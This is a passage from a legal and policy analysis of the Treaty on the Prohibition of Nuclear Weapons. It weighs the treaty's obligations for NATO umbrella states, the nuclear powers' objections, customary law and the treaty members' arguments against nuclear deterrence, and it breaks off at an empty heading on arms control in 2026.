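The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions expressly allows its members to join military operations with non-members that might use the banned weapons. The ban treaty has no such clause, but it does not forbid military alliances. Under Article 11, members that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and the meeting of all members may help them. The treaty gives no court the power to settle the disagreement, so in practice each government will first interpret its terms for itself.

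### What an umbrella state would have to change

The Netherlands is a NATO member and, according to Dall, hosts American nuclear weapons. In an October 2023 letter reported by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' policies on the treaty, the Dutch foreign ministry wrote that the country has "a nuclear weapons task" within NATO. Suppose a later Dutch government joined the treaty and stayed in the alliance.

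If a state hosting American nuclear bombs joined the treaty, it would have to declare whether another state's nuclear weapons were on its territory within 30 days of the treaty taking effect there. Article 4 would then require it to have them removed promptly, by a deadline that members would set at their first meeting. It could not keep a mission to deliver American bombs in wartime, because it could never lawfully take control of them or use them. These changes follow from the bans on hosting, receiving and using nuclear weapons, so they do not depend on how anyone interprets the separate ban on assisting prohibited activities.

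The consequences for alliance planning and military cooperation are less certain:

| Activity | Narrow reading of assistance | Broad reading of assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the United States to threaten or use nuclear weapons for Dutch defence | Forbidden, as a direct inducement | Forbidden |
| Endorsing nuclear deterrence in alliance documents | Possibly allowed, if the wording requests nothing specific | Forbidden, as encouragement |
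| Attending nuclear planning meetings | Allowed as an observer, but not to help plan a strike | Forbidden |
| Escorting American bombers on a nuclear mission | Forbidden, as direct help | Forbidden |
| Letting a ship with nuclear weapons pass through Dutch waters | Allowed | Possibly forbidden |
| Joint exercises and operations with conventional weapons | Allowed | Allowed, if they do not support a nuclear mission |

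On either reading, the Netherlands could keep its promise to defend its allies with conventional forces. It would have to stop asking for nuclear protection, and on the broad reading it would also have to dissociate itself from the nuclear parts of NATO's strategy. The treaty would not require the Netherlands to leave NATO, although the other allies could make a political judgment that its position was unacceptable. An umbrella state that hosts no nuclear weapons, such as Japan, would still face the same questions about planning and requests for protection.

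The Dutch government could not exempt its NATO duties when joining the treaty, because Article 16 forbids reservations. It would also have to pass laws, with criminal penalties, to stop people under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty prohibits. The *Scheme of Bill and TPNW text* from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, for example, proposed a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. Under such laws, a Dutch officer who continued to work on nuclear missions could face prosecution at home.

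### Two ways for a nuclear-armed state to join

A nuclear-armed state can disarm before joining the treaty. If it had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, it must let an international authority verify that it has irreversibly eliminated its nuclear weapons programme. It must also conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that gives credible assurance that it is not diverting declared nuclear material to weapons and has no undeclared material.

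Alternatively, it can join while it still has the weapons, and then:

1. It immediately takes them out of operational service.
2. Within 60 days it submits a plan, with time limits, for destroying them and for eliminating or converting the facilities that supported them.
3. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, which sends it to the next meeting of the members for approval.
4. It destroys the weapons by the members' deadline and accepts the same kind of IAEA inspections as a state that disarmed first.

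The first step would end the state's ability to practise nuclear deterrence long before it had destroyed its last warhead. The treaty's duties do not depend on other states disarming, so a government that feared a nuclear-armed rival would have strong reasons not to join alone.

### Are the verification rules too weak?

The treaty does not name the international authority that would verify disarmament or explain how its inspectors would count warheads, confirm that they were real or look for hidden ones. Members must designate the authority later, and if they have not done so when a state with nuclear weapons joins, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting. When a state hosts another country's weapons, the only proof of removal the treaty requires is a declaration from the host.

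Article 3 requires states that have never had nuclear weapons to have at least a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state reports its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the reports. The Dutch government also objected that such an agreement does not allow the agency to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Sweden had wanted the treaty to require the agency's additional protocol as well, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

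Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which supported the treaty, had argued in the working group that states could agree on a prohibition first and add protocols on elimination once nuclear-armed states joined. Article 8 provides for such protocols. At the conference, Austria said that prohibition had also come before elimination for biological and chemical weapons. Nystuen's comparison also supports the supporters' case, because the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions set deadlines for destroying stockpiles but have no specific inspection systems.

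That reply explains why the negotiators left out the details, and it would have been difficult to design inspections of nuclear arsenals without the states that own them. But it does not show that the existing rules would be good enough. Hiding a few nuclear weapons, unlike hiding a few landmines, might change the balance of power between states. Nystuen also noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention has elaborate rules for verifying destruction. The members would need something comparable before a nuclear-armed state could safely rely on a rival's promise to disarm.

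The Dutch criticism is weaker as a reason for non-nuclear states to stay out. The negotiators missed an opportunity to make the additional protocol compulsory, but the ban treaty does not lower the standard of comprehensive safeguards that the NPT already requires of these states. It also obliges members to maintain any stricter IAEA commitments that were in force when the treaty took effect, so a member that had already accepted the additional protocol must keep it.

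### Victims, withdrawal and other treaties

Under Article 6, each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and other help to victims of nuclear use or testing under its jurisdiction, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members that are able to help must do so. The country where the victims live has the first responsibility, even if another country exploded the weapon. Algeria, for instance, told the conference that it still suffered from French tests on its territory in the early 1960s.

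Under Article 7, a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons is responsible for assisting affected members. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined, so this responsibility does not bind them. But Article 6 preserves any duties they have under other law, so a government can accept the duty to care for its own people without giving up a claim against the state that harmed them.

Members must also encourage other states to join, with the aim of universal membership, but the treaty does not specify how much diplomatic pressure they must apply.

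A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. If it is a party to an armed conflict when the notice expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. A government could still withdraw because it feared for the state's survival, but it could not quickly free itself to use nuclear weapons once an invasion had begun.

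Article 18 preserves members' obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". That condition could support the Dutch complaint that the text placed the ban above the NPT, but the two treaties are unlikely to conflict in law because the NPT does not oblige any state to possess, threaten to use or host nuclear weapons. Ireland argued that the ban complemented and implemented the NPT. The Dutch concern about competing review meetings is stronger, because diplomats could debate disarmament in two places and each side could favour the one where it had more support. The condition in Article 18 matters more for military alliances, because a promise to take part in nuclear missions would conflict directly with the ban.

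### What the treaty settles that the Court left open

For its members, the treaty answers several questions that the judges did not:

| Question | The Court's position in 1996 | The rule for treaty members |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a comprehensive ban on use? | No | Yes |
| May a state use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake? | Undecided | No |
| Could a small strike far from civilians be lawful? | Undecided | No |
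| May a state use them in reprisal during a war? | Undecided | No |
| May a state threaten to use them in self-defence? | It depends on whether the use would be lawful | No |
| May a state possess them? | No general ban | No, apart from the period allowed for destruction |
| When must a state disarm? | It must negotiate and conclude disarmament, with no deadline | By the deadline the members set |
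| Does neutrality protect a country from fallout? | The law of neutrality applies, but the Court did not define its content | The treaty sets no separate rule |

Members of the treaty give up nuclear weapons in all circumstances, so they don't have to settle the hardest questions from the 1996 World Court case, such as whether a strike on warships would escalate or whether a state's survival can outweigh humanitarian law.

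But the states that have accepted these answers do not have nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them had already promised under the NPT not to acquire any. Their main new commitments are not to threaten to use nuclear weapons, host them or help other states with prohibited nuclear activities. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty can still cite the questions the Court left open, and the treaty text gives the people who would suffer from its weapons no new right against it.

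## Why nuclear-armed states reject the treaty, and whether it can bind them

In a paper dated 17 October 2016, the United States asked its NATO allies to vote against negotiating a ban, and "not to merely abstain", when the UN's First Committee voted ten days later. It also asked them to stay out of any talks that went ahead. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition of campaign groups that promoted the treaty, quotes these requests from the leaked paper in *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016). Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no.

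### The official statements

The American paper dealt mostly with military cooperation. Hall (2016), a campaigner, quotes the American government's wording at length in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence*. The government warned that at least nine of the provisions under discussion would directly affect America's ability to protect its allies in Europe and Asia. Under those provisions, the US navy could no longer refuse to say whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, and the air force could no longer send nuclear-capable bombers to reassure an ally. An ally that signed might think the law required it to block all nuclear cooperation within NATO.

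The paper also said that a ban could affect states outside it, even before it entered into force, according to a passage that a reader quoted beneath Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016). The reasoning was that a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

When the conference adopted the treaty in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France said that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to" it. JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017) quotes their joint statement, in which they called the treaty incompatible with nuclear deterrence.

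Russia and China joined these three in October 2018, when the five NPT nuclear-weapon states declared in the UK government's *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that the ban would not bind them, did not contribute to customary law and set no new standards or norms. China, India and Pakistan had only abstained in the 2016 vote. The United Nations reported that India has since also told other governments that the treaty creates no obligations for it and adds nothing to customary law.

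NATO also rejected the treaty in public statements in September 2017 and December 2020. In the second, it said that its members "reject any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence" and that the treaty would not change their legal obligations. The leaders of its member states repeated their opposition at the Vilnius summit in July 2023 and called the treaty incompatible with the alliance's deterrence policy.

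### Has deterrence kept the peace?

The three Western governments said in 2017 that deterrence had kept Europe and North Asia at peace for more than 70 years. A month later, Christopher Ford, the National Security Council official responsible for weapons of mass destruction, made the fullest American case for this view. *Responding to the “Ban”* (Ford, 2017) credited American and allied nuclear weapons with preventing war between great powers and stopping states from changing borders by force in Europe and Asia.

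The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945, the second of which killed about 70 million people. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent four decades as enemies, with crises over Berlin and Cuba, but never fought each other openly on a large scale. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, because governments that start wars usually hope to win with bearable losses. Umbrella states that lost nuclear protection might also build their own nuclear weapons. On this view, supporters of the ban would risk another world war to avoid a nuclear exchange, which has never happened.

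The governments' claim that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for 70 years is too broad. American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War, which began in 1950, although China did not yet have nuclear weapons. Yugoslavia's wars in the 1990s were in Europe. The narrower claim that nuclear-armed great powers have avoided full-scale war with each other fits the record much better. But the memory of 1945, American conventional forces and growing trade could all have contributed, and nobody can determine how much each mattered because there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare.

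Even if deterrence prevents major wars, it may cause more deaths than it prevents. If a war as deadly as the Second World War would otherwise occur every 50 years, deterrence saves an average of 1.4 million lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 700 million people, a 0.2 per cent chance of one each year would cause as many deaths on average. Deterrence would therefore save lives on balance if the annual chance were 0.1 per cent, but not if it were the 0.35 per cent that Nate Silver assumes. Neither side can show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

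Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Countries outside the alliances benefit when great powers stay at peace, since the world wars reached them too, but they did not choose to accept the risk of nuclear war in return. Hall points out that the states that favour a ban see nuclear weapons as a threat to their own security.

### What a ban can do without its targets

The five nuclear-weapon states said in 2018 that the treaty "will not result in the elimination of a single weapon", and so far it has not. Ford argued that because Article VI of the NPT refers to "effective measures", the United States had no duty to negotiate ineffective ones.

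The nuclear-weapon states could point to the success of negotiated cuts. In the UK government's *Explanation of vote* of 2016, Britain, France and the United States noted that the world had fewer nuclear weapons than at any time in over half a century. The largest cuts came from the United States and Russia, which had negotiated limits and inspected each other's forces without relying on a general prohibition. The three governments argued that further cuts required an easing of regional tensions, more trust and better methods of verification, and that a ban would provide none of these.

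Supporters of the treaty reply that security conditions will never be ideal and that disarmament can itself improve them. Hill (2021), a former NATO legal adviser who opposed the treaty, presents this view fairly in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. He accepts that governments have concluded arms-control agreements in difficult times, and warns that repeating promises without acting on them could look like a way to preserve the status quo. The step-by-step method has also weakened since 2016. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026).

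The ban's supporters want to make nuclear weapons less legitimate, so that governments find them harder to defend and allies find them harder to host. They do not expect the ban to remove warheads directly. ICAN used the leaked American paper to support this strategy, arguing that the United States would not warn its allies so urgently about a meaningless treaty. The argument is only partly successful, because a treaty can disrupt an alliance without removing any warheads. For Washington, that would be the worst outcome, because it would weaken deterrence without reducing the number of weapons. But the paper does show that the treaty's ineffectiveness was not the only reason for opposing it.

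Ford also argued that the treaty would hinder disarmament, because Article 1 would stop a nuclear-armed member from helping to remove and dismantle another country's weapons. The treaty hardly prohibits dismantling, since it requires it, but removal is harder to reconcile with its terms. In the 1990s Russia took in the Soviet warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, whereas a member of the ban treaty may not receive nuclear weapons from anyone. The members would probably need a special protocol to allow a similar operation.

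### Pressure on democracies

Voters in the Netherlands, Belgium or Germany could elect a government that would have American nuclear bombs removed from their country, but Russian and Chinese citizens have no comparable way to change their governments' policies. A campaign to make nuclear weapons illegitimate might therefore succeed only in democracies and leave their adversaries better armed. Ford accused the treaty's supporters of drawing a false equivalence between the United States and undemocratic states that wanted to overturn the international order.

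A 2017 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argued that the draft treaty's ban on hosting nuclear weapons would put NATO at a disadvantage without requiring Russia to move anything. It was written by a longtime supporter of withdrawing American nuclear weapons from Europe as part of a verified agreement under which Russia would put its own shorter-range weapons into central storage. Hill reports frustration within NATO that campaigners concentrate on Western countries. He found that ICAN listed partner organisations in 103 countries, but only two in Russia, two in China and none in North Korea.

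The treaty's supporters answer that its rules are the same for everyone. *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that an alliance of democracies has to take account of what its parliaments and citizens want. It also argues that allies can reassure each other with troops and other conventional forces. Removing American bombs from European bases would still leave the United States, Britain and France with nuclear missiles on submarines.

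These replies show that the disadvantage to NATO might be small, but they do not show that Russia and China face equal pressure. Campaigners have good reason to work where they can operate freely, but they have no equivalent influence in Moscow or Beijing. This imbalance is the strongest official objection to the treaty as a political strategy. It is a weaker objection to the prohibition itself, because a rule against a dangerous practice is not wrong just because some governments are harder to persuade.

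Ford also thought the treaty could trap a small state. A member cannot complete its withdrawal during a war, so if a stronger neighbour invaded, the member could not lawfully build nuclear weapons or seek an ally's nuclear protection. He said the rules "sound almost like they would require national suicide". Few countries could build a bomb during an invasion, so in practice the member would be giving up an ally's nuclear protection. It could still accept conventional help of the kind Ukraine has received since 2022, but a government with a nuclear-armed neighbour might reasonably consider that too little.

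### Has the ban weakened the NPT?

Britain, France and the United States predicted in 2016 that a ban would deepen the division among NPT members and threaten their habit of deciding by consensus. An American delegate, John Bravaco, later spoke of an "enormous cost" to the NPT's political process, according to Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*. Hill describes the worry that, if governments came to see the ban as an alternative to the NPT, a state could get public credit for joining the ban while avoiding the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency has developed through the NPT. Ford feared that some states might leave the NPT.

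Supporters say that the ban carries out Article VI of the NPT and was never meant to replace that treaty. A Swiss government working group gave them some independent support on the legal point in 2018, when it concluded that the two treaties did not conflict, although it advised Switzerland not to join the ban for the time being. Hall suspected that the warnings about the NPT were partly a threat, since the nuclear-armed states could refuse to cooperate and so cause the damage they predicted.

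The more serious predictions have not come true. No state has left the NPT in favour of the ban. The NPT review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document, but the first failed before the ban negotiations began, mainly over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The second failed because Russia refused to accept the final text, which referred to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant its forces had occupied. States were already divided over disarmament before the ban treaty, and that division was one of the reasons for it.

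### Could the ban become customary law?

The nuclear-armed states are right that the treaty itself does not bind them. But its prohibitions could still bind them as customary law, which explains why NATO's members and the five nuclear-weapon states specifically denied that the ban contributes to such law.

The International Court of Justice considered a claim of this kind in 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a 1958 convention's method for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had not ratified the convention. The Court rejected the claim. It said a treaty rule can become customary law even within a short time, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and shows a belief that the law requires it. The judges gave little weight to the conduct of states that had joined the convention, because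 those states were only applying it.

That last point is a problem for a customary ban on nuclear weapons. More than 180 states do not have them, but nearly all of these states had already promised under the NPT not to acquire them, so their restraint doesn't show that they believe a separate customary rule exists. The ban treaty had 75 parties when its first Review Conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News. About forty states have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, and most of them have openly rejected the ban. Hill's conclusion that the treaty is unlikely to produce a customary prohibition under current law seems right.

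Ford went further and argued that the treaty disproves any customary ban on possession, because it lets a state join while it still has nuclear weapons and destroy them later. This does not follow, because states need time to destroy their weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, and nobody takes that as evidence that chemical weapons are lawful. Ford's argument also leaves open whether custom could prohibit using nuclear weapons before it prohibited having them.

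### Who is specially affected?

Under the 1969 judgment, a customary rule needs support from the states it specially affects. Hill sees a strong argument that nuclear-armed states and members of nuclear alliances are specially affected, since they would have to change their defence policies. If so, they can prevent a customary ban from forming by refusing to support it. Ford assumed as much when he said that the states whose practice and legal beliefs mattered did not support the ban.

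Judge Shahabuddeen had rejected this view in his 1996 dissent. He thought that for a weapon that could annihilate mankind, the test should be who would suffer from its use, not who owns it. By that test every state is specially affected, because each has an equal right to exist. A country such as the Marshall Islands, which has already experienced fallout, could also argue that it knows the effects better than most nuclear-armed states do.

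The International Law Commission's 2018 commentary gives some support to both positions. It describes specially affected states as those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and adds that the term does not refer to a state's power. For a rule on foreign investment, for example, it would count both the countries that send capital and those that receive it. By analogy, both states that have nuclear weapons and states exposed to them should count as specially affected.

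This broader reading gives the nuclear-armed states no privileged position, but it does not create a ban. Under the narrower reading, the refusals of the United States and of umbrella states such as the Netherlands, which hosts American weapons, would weigh heavily against a customary rule. Under the broader one, those refusals would count alongside the views of the exposed states, and practice would still be far from uniform. Umbrella states belong to both groups. Japan, for example, relies on American nuclear weapons and has suffered nuclear attack, so its practice is relevant whichever test a court applies.

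### Who could claim to be a persistent objector?

Even if enough states changed their minds and a customary ban on nuclear use formed, a state that had objected to it throughout would be exempt. The International Court of Justice applied this idea in a 1951 fishing dispute between Britain and Norway. Britain relied on a supposed rule limiting how wide a bay a state could enclose as its own waters. The judges said the rule would not bind Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its coast.

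According to the International Law Commission, the objection must be clear, known to other states and maintained persistently from the time the rule is forming. The United States has an excellent claim to meet this test, since Arthur Dean denied in 1961 that using nuclear weapons was illegal and later American governments have consistently defended that position.

Russia's record is less consistent. The Soviet Union voted for the 1961 declaration against nuclear use and offered to sign a convention banning it. If a customary ban had formed soon afterwards, Russia's recent objections would have come too late, but the Court found in 1996 that no such rule existed, so they are probably still in time. North Korea is in the weakest position of the nine because it voted in 2016 to start negotiating the ban. It would need other evidence that it had objected.

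Each umbrella state would need its own exemption from a customary ban. Dutch pilots who dropped American bombs would be acting for the Netherlands, so America's objection would not protect the Dutch government. The Netherlands has a good record of objecting, having voted against the treaty and joined NATO's statements. Sweden, by contrast, voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, though it denied that existing law prohibited every use of nuclear weapons, and it joined NATO in 2024. Sweden can still object because no customary ban has formed yet, but its record of objecting is shorter than that of the Netherlands.

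Hill thinks that NATO's statements make a customary ban less likely to form and preserve the members' right to an exemption if one does. He expects the members to repeat the statements from time to time. However, the exemption would cover only a new rule against nuclear weapons, not the humanitarian rules that these states already accept.

### Would a peremptory norm override their objection?

A few rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, allow no exceptions. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines such a rule, called a peremptory norm or *jus cogens*, as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and from which no state may depart. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and the International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that the persistent objector rule does not apply to these norms. If a peremptory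 norm prohibited the use of nuclear weapons, decades of objection would not exempt the United States.

Opponents of nuclear weapons could try to establish this in two ways. First, they could claim that the prohibition on nuclear weapons is itself a peremptory norm. But the commission requires a very large and representative majority of states to accept such a norm, which is wider acceptance than ordinary customary law needs. A prohibition that has not yet become customary could hardly meet that standard, so this argument fails for the same reason as the claim about custom.

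The other argument starts from existing law:

1. The basic rules of humanitarian law are peremptory.
2. Every use of nuclear weapons would violate those rules.
3. No state may therefore use nuclear weapons, whatever it has objected to.

The first premise has considerable support. The International Law Commission included the basic rules of humanitarian law in its 2022 list of peremptory norms. In 1996 the Court had called the fundamental rules "intransgressible", although it did not decide whether they were peremptory. The second premise is harder to support, because the Court could not say that every small nuclear strike would be illegal. Peremptory status prevents states from opting out of the rules but does not change what the rules prohibit.

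The argument still has consequences for particular attacks. If the United States deliberately attacked a city's population with nuclear weapons, neither its history of objection nor any agreement with its allies could make the attack lawful. An umbrella state could not lawfully help carry it out, and a treaty promising such help would be void. The North Atlantic Treaty would remain valid because, as Hill notes, it does not mention nuclear weapons and lets each ally choose how to respond to an attack. For a strike on warships far from land, the argument does not change either state's legal position under the Court's 1996 opinion.

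### Effects outside the treaty

Opponents of the treaty have put considerable diplomatic effort into resisting it. In October 2020, as the treaty approached the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to states that had joined, calling their decision "a strategic error" and urging them to withdraw their ratifications (Euronews 2020, citing a letter obtained by the Associated Press). None of them withdrew before the treaty took effect.

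There is less evidence that pressure changed votes in 2016. Hall reports that delegates told ICAN about several cases of pressure. She watched Afghanistan's delegate leave the room before the vote and return afterwards, and counted at least seven states that missed this vote but took part in all the others. These absences are consistent with pressure, but they do not show who applied it or why each delegate left.

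Parliaments in some allied countries also affected government policy. According to Hill, the Dutch parliament's motion of April 2016 was an important reason the Netherlands attended the negotiations. In its coalition agreement of September 2020, Belgium's government promised to examine how the treaty could give new impetus to disarmament, but did not promise to join. NATO's partners have had more freedom than its members. Austria, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Malta ratified the treaty while taking part in the alliance's Partnership for Peace.

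Campaigners often cite divestment as evidence that the treaty affects companies in countries that have not joined it. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for government and education workers, announced that it would sell its investments in producers of nuclear weapons. The timing suggests a connection, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund had begun excluding such companies by 2006, more than a decade before the treaty, so investors had other reasons too. Selling shares also has little effect on a company's nuclear work when governments pay for it. Hill suggested that suppliers might refuse to sell equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses to NATO, but he presented this as a possibility to study and gave no example.

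The NATO allies Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands attended the treaty members' first meeting as observers, in Vienna in June 2022, although Germany said there that it could not join because of NATO's nuclear deterrence. The Netherlands stayed away from the second meeting in 2023, and none of the four attended the third in March 2025. By then Russia's war in Ukraine had made European governments more anxious to preserve American protection.

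## The treaty members' case against deterrence, 2021 to 2026

The ban treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its members had no way to make a nuclear-armed state disarm, so they have spent much of the time since arguing that deterrence endangers their own countries. This is an argument about security, as is the usual defense that nuclear-armed governments give for their arsenals, and it does not depend on proving that nuclear weapons are illegal.

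### The meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2025

The members first met in Vienna from 21 to 23 June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In their declaration, "Our commitment to a world free of nuclear weapons", they condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. By including implicit threats, they criticized the standing deterrence policies of the United States, Britain and France as well as Vladimir Putin's warnings. As UNODA records, the members also adopted the Vienna Action Plan for carrying out the treaty and set the deadlines that the negotiators had left to them. A nuclear-armed state that joins has ten years to destroy its weapons, and a state that hosts another country's weapons has 90 days to have them removed.

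The second meeting took place in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2023, with 59 members and 35 observer states, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *TPNW2MSP*. In their declaration, which the Arms Control Association's *TPNW States Challenge Nuclear Deterrence Doctrine* quotes, the members said that attempts to justify deterrence give "false credence to the value of nuclear weapons for national security" and increase the chance that more states will acquire the weapons and that existing arsenals will grow.

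They also asked Austria to coordinate consultations on their security concerns. The resulting document, the United Nations' *Rapport du coordonnateur du processus consultatif concernant les préoccupations des États* (2025), says that Austria had to explain more clearly the dangers that members see in nuclear weapons and deterrence, and to challenge deterrence with new scientific evidence about the weapons' effects and risks. Austria held six online consultations, which included the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICAN and outside experts, among them Patricia Lewis, whose Chatham House study had described thirteen near misses.

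The only governments in the consultations were those that had signed or joined the treaty. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led the consultations, called them an "initially internal discussion" in the European Leadership Network's *Time to engage seriously with the TPNW's security concerns*. No nuclear-armed or umbrella state was there to object, so the report is best read as one side's case.

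The treaty's members discussed deterrence at their third meeting, in New York from 3 to 7 March 2025. The United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 55 members and 31 observers as present. The members' declaration, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW meeting of states parties sets out the next phase of work*, described deterrence as "posited on the very existence of nuclear risk". According to UNA-UK's *TPNW states reject nuclear deterrence as a legitimate security strategy*, they also said that deterrence makes nuclear war more likely rather than preventing it.

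That assertion goes further than the report, in which Austria wrote that nobody can be certain whether deterrence works. If that is right, the members cannot know that deterrence makes nuclear war more likely on balance. But the report's main argument depends only on the weaker claim that deterrence carries some risk of nuclear war, which they can know.

### The argument step by step

Stripped of its supporting detail, the argument runs:

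1. Deterrence works only if a state is willing to use its nuclear weapons.
2. Deterrence can fail, and a state that is willing to use the weapons may then do so.
3. Their use could do grave harm to countries that had no part in the decision.
4. Those countries have not accepted this danger and cannot control it.
5. Deterrence is therefore a threat to their security.

Defenders of deterrence accept the first premise, which the members use to explain why the two sides mean different things by "reducing nuclear risk". In the United Nations document, the members complain that nuclear-armed states want to prevent misunderstandings that could upset deterrence but reject limits on using the weapons, such as a promise never to use them first. The nuclear-armed states fear that such limits would make their threats less credible. To a country outside the dispute, a limit on use looks like protection,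 but it could encourage an attack if it weakened deterrence.

The second premise requires only that deterrence could fail. The members cite past near misses and the fallibility of people and machines. They also find the usual appeal to rational leaders circular, since supporters say that deterrence works because leaders are cautious, and that leaders are cautious because of deterrence. A leader who is reckless, badly informed or losing control of the country might not be cautious.

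Austria weakened this part of the case by claiming that nuclear weapons have never prevented conflicts involving the states that own them. Nobody could know this, because any wars that deterrence prevented cannot be observed. The report is right that states without nuclear weapons have attacked states with them, as when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Such cases show that deterrence does not always work, which is enough to support the premise. VCDNP's *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) attributes to the report the stronger conclusion that deterrence is "bound to fail eventually". That does not follow, because the annual risk could fall fast enough for it never to happen.

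The members base the third premise partly on the research into fallout and famine, but they also cite dangers closer to the fighting. Several border nuclear-armed states or countries that host nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, for instance, lies between Russia and China. Strikes on bases near a border could send radioactive dust and large numbers of refugees across it. Electromagnetic pulses from the explosions could disable communications and hospitals in neighbouring countries. An enemy might also attack a missile submarine near the coast of a state outside the war. Governments have to plan for such harm even though not every nuclear strike would cause it.

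As their fourth premise, the members say in the United Nations document that they face these risks against their will and that the international community has never accepted a right to impose them. Nuclear-armed states keep their targeting plans secret, so other governments cannot tell how much danger they are in. The members must trust leaders they did not choose never to make a serious mistake, and they know of no arrangement for compensating countries that are not fighting in a war.

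The conclusion follows if it means only that deterrence gives other countries a legitimate security concern. Someone living below a neighbour's badly maintained dam has such a concern, even if the dam prevents floods and never breaks. Kmentt summarised the dispute by saying that one side's security policy "creates security concerns for the other side".

The members also make the stronger claim that deterrence makes them less secure overall. The five steps do not establish this, because they leave out whatever protection deterrence provides. Austria tried to avoid weighing that protection against the risks by arguing that even a small chance of failure is unacceptable when the consequences are so grave. But abolition would carry small chances of catastrophe too, for example if a state hid some warheads or rebuilt its arsenal during a war. A rule against all such chances would exclude both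 policies, so the members still have to show that abolition is safer.

### Does deterrence protect bystanders as well?

The report acknowledges that supporters of deterrence call nuclear weapons the ultimate insurance policy. If the weapons have kept the peace between great powers, countries outside the alliances benefit too.

Kiribati, a Pacific island state that belongs to the ban treaty, has reason to fear both conventional war and nuclear weapons, since foreign powers brought both to its islands without giving its people a real say. American and Japanese forces fought a major battle on its Tarawa atoll in 1943. Britain and later the United States exploded nuclear weapons at Christmas Island, also part of Kiribati.

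Austria replied that the peace between great powers since 1945 is statistically too short to prove that deterrence works. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a war on the scale of the two world wars would begin once every 50 years on average, or with a 2 per cent chance each year. The chance of 80 years without such a war would be 0.98 to the 80th power, or about 20 per cent. It would take about 150 years of peace for the chance of this happening even without nuclear weapons to fall to 5 per cent.

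The record is still some evidence for deterrence. If nuclear weapons had made such wars almost impossible, 80 years of peace would be nearly certain, so the record is about five times as likely under that theory as under luck. But other possible causes of that peace explain the record equally well.

Historians could find better evidence in government archives by studying crises in which leaders considered war and decided against it, and asking whether fear of nuclear weapons was the reason. This would be more informative than counting peaceful years, although leaders often have several reasons and governments keep many of the relevant papers secret.

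Researchers can also compare pairs of hostile states with and without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear devices. Supporters of deterrence can point out that the war stayed limited, but critics can answer that nuclear weapons did not prevent it. There are few such pairs, and rivals often acquire the weapons because they already expect to fight, so the comparison is unlikely to settle whether deterrence works.

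Nuclear-armed states, for their part, could release their records of false alarms and their estimates of the damage their plans would cause abroad. Austria and others sought something close to those estimates at the 2026 NPT conference, where they proposed that nuclear-weapon states report on how their planning takes account of humanitarian harm beyond the target area. Such reports would help other governments judge how severe the harm could be, even if its probability remained uncertain.

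Suppose researchers found all this evidence, and it showed that deterrence makes world wars rarer but creates a small risk of a worse war. Governments would still disagree about how to weigh a war that killed tens of millions against a less likely one from which civilisation might not recover. The possibility of no recovery is a strong reason to give the second war more weight. Yet abolition would not remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. If a great war broke out afterwards, each side might race to rebuild them, and the first to succeed might use them before the other caught up.

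Evidence also could not decide who has the right to make the choice. In the United Nations document, the members ask who decides that such risks are worth taking, and with what legitimacy. Even if deterrence made Kiribati safer on balance, the nuclear-armed states would have made the choice for it. But ending deterrence would also impose risks on people who had not chosen them. If the United States withdrew its nuclear protection from Estonia because other countries objected, Estonians would face a greater danger of invasion. The members have shown that countries exposed to these risks deserve a hearing, but not that their objection should always prevail over the fears of countries that rely on deterrence.

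### Arms control in 2026

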